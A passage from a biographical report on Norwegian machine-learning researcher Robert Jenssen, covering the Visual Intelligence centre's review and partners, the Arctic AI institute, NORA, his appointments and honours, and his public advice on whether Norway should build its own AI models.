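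Importance maps can also fail to show how pixels work together. In the four-pixel image, suppose that either A or B is enough to keep the representation unchanged. The similarity is then 1 for every mask except the one showing C and D, where it is 0, so A and B score 1 and C and D score 0.67. If both A and B are needed instead, the similarity is 1 only when both are visible, so A and B score 0.33 and C and D score 0. Programs commonly stretch each set of scores to run from black to white for display, which would make the two maps identical. The uncertainties differ, but a doctor who looked only at the importance map could not tell whether one of the two areas would have been enough.

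### The midway review and the partners' hopes

Most descriptions of the centre's work come from people and organisations involved in it, including the Norwegian Computing Center, whose chief executive, André Teigland, sat on Visual Intelligence's board in 2021. The most important outside judgement is the Research Council's midway review.

On 18 March 2025 the council's portfolio board for innovation decided to continue Visual Intelligence under its existing contract, according to Forskningsrådet's *Møteprotokoll Porteføljestyre for innovasjon, møte 3/25* (2025). The board's chair declared a general conflict of interest and left the meeting for this item. Visual Intelligence, like the others, had to explain in its 2025 progress report how it would follow the reviewers' recommendations.

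The board passed Visual Intelligence along with every other centre whose review it considered that day, 16 in all, with six more still to come. All seven centres in the 2015 review also continued. The result shows that Visual Intelligence met the standard for continued funding, but it can't show that the centre did better than the others. Judging that would require the panel's reasons, which the minutes leave out. SFI NORCICS, a cybersecurity centre from the same round, links to its panel's full report in its *Underway Assessment*.

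A remark by Anne Kjersti Fahlvik of the Research Council is even weaker evidence. In an interview for NorwAI's *AI for Ocean and Health*, she was asked about a different centre and mentioned "solid SFIs and SFFs [Centres of Excellence] in Tromsø", but she named four other cities in the same sentence.

Another way to judge the centre is by whether its partners got what they wanted. Three of them described their hopes in the 2021 report, and the Norwegian Computing Center and the centre have since described the work done with each.

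| Partner | Hopes in 2021 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| KSAT | Fully automatic monitoring of the sea in near-real time, with documented quality | Exploring foundation models for oil spills; a doctoral project tied to the centre |
| GE Vingmed Ultrasound | Automatic measurements that work on a wider range of patients, for use in future products | A network that finds measurement points in heart scans |
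| Institute of Marine Research | Help with bottlenecks in data processing, and a community for sharing problems | Models that detect fish in acoustic data, count seal pups from the air and classify plankton |

The research clearly follows what the partners asked for, but it is much less certain whether they use the results. KSAT wanted a working surveillance service, and the oil spill work was still exploratory in its latest description. GE expected results it could put straight into products, but there is no account of a product that contains the centre's network. The seismic work may be the closest to use, because Norsk Regnesentral has built an interactive tool on the foundation model and shows it mapping the boundary between oil and gas in the Troll field. Norsk Regnesentral doesn't claim, however, that Equinor or Aker BP has adopted the tool.

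Norsk Regnesentral's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) states that customers often build the institute's solutions into systems they use every day. This statement covers all of the institute's contract research, so it isn't evidence about Visual Intelligence in particular. The report also states that the institute's five SFIs largely secure its professional and financial development for the next few years.

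There is better evidence that the partners still value the collaboration. In June 2025 KSAT received a Research Council grant for an industrial doctorate closely connected to the centre's Earth observation work. This is at least a step towards what Jökulsson had hoped for in 2021, that the centre would train doctoral candidates his company could later hire. About 85 researchers came to the centre's annual workshop that September. The same month, Visual Intelligence hosted researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in London, so the partnership the two had agreed in 2021 was still active.

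### The Arctic institute

Jenssen also directs [AI]², the Arctic Institute for AI in Science and Innovation, with Elisabeth Wetzer and Georgios Leontidis as co-directors. UiT's Faculty of Science and Technology hosts it, and it grows partly out of Visual Intelligence. The fullest description of the institute is in UiT's job advertisement *Up to 5 PhD Fellows in Machine Learning*, which has a deadline of 17 June 2026.

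The institute is meant to work on problems facing Europe and the wider world, especially in the Arctic, where the climate, international rivalry and new technology are changing the security situation. Two or three of the advertised positions were for forecasting and for detailed modelling of local weather, which could help a drone fly safely on a search and rescue mission. One or two were for monitoring land and sea, for instance by finding ships or pollution in satellite data. The last was for monitoring infrastructure and predicting failures.

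The institute's stated principle is to choose important problems first and then develop methods for them, rather than build a favourite "AI hammer" and look for something to use it on. This approach has something in common with Visual Intelligence, since an SFI is also supposed to start from its partners' needs. The advertisement's list of possible research directions is still mostly about methods, and includes two of the old centre's main concerns, uncertainty and interpretable models. The choice of problems has changed more. Preparedness and security have become central, while health, one of Visual Intelligence's four areas, is not among the themes for the new positions.

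In June 2026 [AI]² was still in what UiT called a build-up phase. The new doctoral fellows were to belong formally to the UiT Machine Learning Group and join Visual Intelligence's graduate school. That month Siyan Chen, Wickstrøm and Jenssen presented a related study of how well AI weather models predict local wind speeds in northern Norway, and in August Jenssen took part in an event on how AI could make Arctic societies more resilient and secure. It is too soon to judge the institute by its own results.

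The institute also has a practical purpose because the new three-year positions will outlast Visual Intelligence's funding. Fellows who started after the June deadline and serve the full term will finish in 2029 or later.

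## NORA, other appointments, honours and public advice

UiT was one of seven institutions that founded the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA) in 2018, two years before Jenssen's group won the funding for Visual Intelligence. The founders' own accounts of its founding don't mention him.

### How NORA began

Khrono, a Norwegian newspaper about higher education, carried the first announcement of NORA on 2 October 2018, according to Simula's *NORA*. The founders were the Simula Research Laboratory and six universities: UiT, Oslo, Bergen, Agder, OsloMet and the Norwegian University of Life Sciences.

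The founders wanted to strengthen Norwegian research and education in AI, machine learning and robotics. They expected NORA to arrange meetings for researchers and students, help its partners develop joint projects and connect them with companies. It also took on special responsibility for activities aimed at Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programmes. The University of Bergen's *New consortium to strengthen research and education in artificial intelligence* adds that NORA would support start-ups and improve understanding of AI's limitations and its ethical and social effects.

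Each of the seven institutions had one seat on NORA's board. Pinar Heggernes of Bergen became the first chair, and Kenneth Ruud took UiT's seat. *Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA)* (2018), a University of Oslo briefing for the board of its science faculty, attributes the initiative to the seven institutions jointly.

Neither these accounts nor his UiT profile calls Jenssen a co-founder. He may have helped UiT prepare for its membership, but the accounts name only Ruud as a UiT representative.

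Jenssen's later links with NORA are easier to confirm. The list of his work at UiT The Arctic University of Norway includes "To Tromsø to discuss artificial intelligence", a 2024 article on the university's website to which Klas Pettersen also contributed. Pettersen had led NORA's secretariat, according to the University of Bergen's *New Chair of the Board of AI Consortium*. NORA was the main partner of the 2025 Northern Lights conference, and Jenssen was a keynote speaker at NORA's annual conference that year.

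### What NORA has built

A year after its launch, NORA had nine partners, all of which had contributed to a common AI strategy. Simula's *NORA's 9 institutions have joined forces on AI with a new strategy* describes this as unusual for Norway. The business school BI counted 15 partners when it joined in November 2021 (BI, 2021).

NORA now has a national research school for doctoral students and networks for industry and start-ups, according to the University of Bergen's *Partners*. It also has a network of research advisers who help partners write joint funding applications. When Østfold University College joined, its *Is your research within artificial intelligence, machine learning, and robotics* listed this first among the benefits for staff. The partners describe these services in some detail but don't measure how much additional research has resulted.

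NORA also represents Norwegian researchers abroad. On 26 February 2025 it signed an agreement in Stockholm with the national academic AI centres of Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Iceland. The centres wanted universities to have a stronger common voice, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *National academic AI centers in the Nordics formalize collaboration*. The Pioneer Centre signed for Denmark. Jenssen is an adjunct professor there, but that doesn't show that he had any part in the agreement.

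In *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, Norway's research minister, Aasland (2026), told the NORA consortium's annual conference that researchers were central to the country's AI policy and that NORA had therefore been an obvious member of a delegation abroad.

### Part-time and advisory posts

Jenssen currently holds two adjunct professorships and three seats on scientific advisory boards outside UiT. Few of the starting dates are public.

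| Post | Known dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct professor, Norwegian Computing Center | Began in 2013 or later | Current |
| Adjunct professor, Pioneer Centre for AI, Copenhagen | Start not published | Current |
| Advisory board, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Germany | Start not published | Current |
| Advisory board, DIREC, Denmark's digital research centre | Start not published | Current |
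| Advisory board, SequoIA, a French AI cluster | Start not published | Current |
| Head of NOBIM, Norway's society for image processing and pattern recognition | Not published | Past |
| Governing Board, International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) | Serving in 2013 or later | Probably past |
| Associate editor, *Pattern Recognition* | Serving in 2013 or later | Probably past |
| General chair, Scandinavian Conference on Image Analysis | 2017 | Past |

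In Oslo he joined the department for statistical analysis, pattern recognition and image analysis, according to the Norwegian Computing Center. The collaboration still produces research, including *Neural Operator Function Embedding*, a 2026 NeurIPS paper co-authored by Arnt-Børre Salberg of the computing center. Jenssen has presented the paper as a way to visualise climate data.

His work in Copenhagen includes an Arctic AI programme that the Pioneer Centre held at Denmark's natural history museum in June 2026. The Norwegian Computing Center lists him as an organiser with Tian Tian and Tommy Sonne Alstrøm. Alstrøm and Jenssen had already worked together on *FreqRISE* (2025), a method for explaining networks that analyse time series. Like RELAX, it hides parts of the input and measures what changes, but the parts are frequencies rather than pixels. This suits signals such as a steady hum,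 where the useful information is in the pitch rather than in any single moment. In tests on several tasks, FreqRISE did better than strong existing methods.

Jenssen's profile at UiT The Arctic University of Norway lists the three advisory boards under "International Leadership". The heading slightly overstates the role, since advisers comment on an institute's research but don't run it. An invitation from a Max Planck institute is still a sign of standing outside Norway. SequoIA is one of France's new "AI Excellence Clusters", funded by the national investment plan France 2030. An older Norwegian copy of the profile, with entries up to 2025, lists the same three boards, so he had probably joined all of them by about the end of 2025.

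Jenssen's posts in professional societies are older. When he joined the Norwegian Computing Center, he sat on the IAPR's Governing Board and on a technical committee on machine learning for signal processing at the IEEE, the engineers' association. He was also an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition*. His current profile lists none of these posts, which suggests he has left them. NOBIM calls him a former head but gives no dates.

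Jenssen and Kerstin Bach edited the proceedings of the Norwegian AI Society's 2025 symposium, and both contributed to UiT's announcement of a national AI conference in Tromsø that June.

### Honours since 2017

Jenssen's profile lists eight honours from 2017 onwards. Some of them reward other people's work at least as much as his.

| Year | Honour | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Best Student Paper, Scandinavian Conference on Image Analysis | A student's paper; Jenssen was supervisor |
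| 2018 | Outstanding Lecturer Award, UiT's science faculty | Teaching |
| 2018 | Best paper, International Medical Informatics Association | The delirium study led by Mikalsen |
| 2022 | Best Paper, Colour and Visual Computing Symposium | A research paper |
| 2023 | Dissertation Award, Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Society | Daniel Trosten's thesis; Jenssen was co-supervisor |
| 2024 | Best Paper, *Pattern Recognition Letters* | A research paper |
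| 2025 | Research and Development Award, UiT | Research at the university |
| 2026 | Fellow of the IAPR | Contributions to the field |

The profile doesn't name the winning papers from 2022 and 2024 or their authors, so Jenssen's share in them is unclear. This matters because he lists the 2018 medical prize among his own honours, although the UiT Machine Learning Group announced it as an award to Mikalsen.

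The Research and Development Award is one of UiT's yearly prizes. In 2017 it went to Torbjørn Eltoft, the co-author of Jenssen's earliest papers, and the jury gave written reasons, according to CIRFA's *UiT’s Research and Development Award to Torbjørn Eltoft* (2017). The next winner was Balpreet Ahluwalia, whom UiT (2018) honoured for extensive work in optics, including a new kind of microscope. These examples suggest that the prize usually recognises a body of work rather than one paper. Jenssen's profile lists the award and the year but not the jury's reasons, so it is unclear whether the jury was thinking of his methods, the research centre or both. The prize comes from his own employer, which gave its young researcher award to his former student Kampffmeyer in the same year. The two awards at least show that the university thought highly of the group.

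The IAPR Fellowship is stronger outside recognition because it comes from an international federation. NOBIM reported that the IAPR honoured Jenssen at its 2026 conference for outstanding contributions to pattern recognition and machine learning, a broad description that doesn't single out any result. Jenssen thanked Ingela Nyström and Jianying Hu for endorsing him and the Norwegian IAPR society for nominating him.

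A society he had once led nominated him, and he had earlier sat on the association's board. Such ties are normal for a fellowship, since national societies nominate people they know, often for service to the association. But unlike the 2013 remote sensing prize, the honour wasn't judged by strangers.

### Should Norway build its own AI models?

The public record of Jenssen's policy advice consists mostly of titles, dates and event summaries, so his exact recommendations are often unclear. His most frequent subject is Norway's own ability to develop AI.

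At NORA's 2025 annual conference, in Halden, he gave a keynote and joined a panel on AI as critical national infrastructure, according to Visual Intelligence. The phrase puts AI in the same class as electricity and telephone networks, which so many other services depend on that the state has to make sure they keep working. One objection is that the comparison fits data centres better than models, because a model can be out of date within a year while a power line lasts for decades. A country might therefore get more security from people who can judge and replace models than from owning any particular one.

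That August he took part in a debate about research-driven innovation in AI. In August 2026 he took part in another, which Visual Intelligence organised at Arendalsuka, a yearly political festival in southern Norway. It was about the value of Norwegian AI skills and models, and the other participants included Dag Rune Olsen, Line Eikvil and Karianne Tung. Tung had visited UiT as digitalisation minister the year before and said the university was far ahead in AI.

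The organisers argued that Norway is already among the leaders in using AI but must invest much more heavily in its own expertise and models to stay innovative. They linked this to "digital sovereignty", a country's control over the technology it relies on, and acknowledged technical, organisational and political obstacles. Jenssen directs the centre that organised the debate, so he probably broadly agrees, although the summary isn't a record of what he said. The centre, whose current funding ends in 2028, would also be an obvious candidate for some of the extra money.

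Earlier that year, the writers Raabe and Sterri had called for Norway to test the AI models it was coming to depend on. NTNU's *Norway Shouldn’t Just Test AI Models* (2026) replied that testing was not enough. It argued that Norway has strong research groups, good registry data and a high level of public trust, and should use them to build specialised models with industry and the public sector.

If "own models" means general models that compete with those of the largest American and Chinese companies, training them would be extremely expensive for a small country. Specialised models are a more modest aim, and Visual Intelligence already has one, the seismic model trained on Norway's national data store. The case for building is strongest where Norway has data that foreign developers lack. Elsewhere it may be cheaper to adapt an existing model, provided someone has checked how well it works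 under Norwegian conditions.

Jenssen's own research gives some support to people who want more testing. He, Siyan Chen and six colleagues compared two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNet3, with a leading conventional forecast. They used several years of wind measurements from stations in northern Norway, where narrow fjords make the wind hard to predict. The conventional forecast had a typical error of 2.89 metres per second, compared with 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet3.

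In the local test, the two imported models came within about 2.5 per cent of the conventional forecast, and they did about as well in years after their training data ended. These results support using foreign models. But all three systems badly underestimated strong winds, which matter most to a boat or a rescue drone, and this weakness still needs work.

*Beyond Clean Test Sets* (2026), another paper Jenssen co-authored, makes a similar case in medicine. Valentina Corbetta and colleagues added artificial marks to eye photographs and mammograms so that the marks correlated with certain diagnoses, then tested models that process images and text together. When the researchers removed the marks, the models could still use the signs of disease, so a test on clean images alone would not have revealed that they also relied on the marks. When the marks pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the models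 tended to follow them, and their performance fell faster than that of ordinary image networks.

Testing and building overlap, since both need people who understand how the models work. The disagreement is over which should get limited money first.

On 28 September 2026 Jenssen published "En anbefaling til statsminister Støre" ("A recommendation to Prime Minister Støre") with Dag Rune Olsen, Jørgen Berge and Bente Haug, UiT's vice-rector for region and society. UiT lists the article without a summary, and the recommendation isn't clear from the title, so the listing isn't evidence that Jenssen supports a particular policy. If the article was about AI, their employer had a stake in the subject, because UiT has an agreement with the AI infrastructure company Aker Nscale. Under the agreement, UiT will set up an innovation centre in Narvik and a research centre to bring together AI work from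 all its faculties.

### Democracy, schools and public talks

Jenssen also speaks about how AI affects people who do not develop it. He gave a talk and joined a panel on how AI affects democratic processes, organised by the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters. The machine learning group's announcement does not include his views on the question. In 2024 he spoke at a patient safety conference and gave a talk on what AI is and how people can use or misuse it. He has also spoken to nurses, blood transfusion specialists and people in the ocean industries, and in May 2026 he discussed sustainable fisheries on national radio. None of the talks, interviews and articles that UiT lists for him from 2024 to 2026 has a title about loss of control over AI or catastrophic risk.

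His most critical public comment was probably in April 2025, about a school report that a municipality had produced with the help of AI. Two UiT researchers told the newspaper Nordlys that they saw serious ethical and legal problems with using AI in municipal casework. According to the headline, using AI in the report might be against the law. Visual Intelligence's notice of the story doesn't name the researchers, but the file name of its picture is "jenssen_aslaksen", so Jenssen was very probably one of them.

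A municipality could answer that the law governs the decision and the evidence for it, whatever tool the staff used to write the text. On that view, officials should check their reports properly, but a ban on AI would go too far. However, checking is difficult if nobody knows which passages AI wrote, and residents can't challenge a source or an argument that no official can explain.
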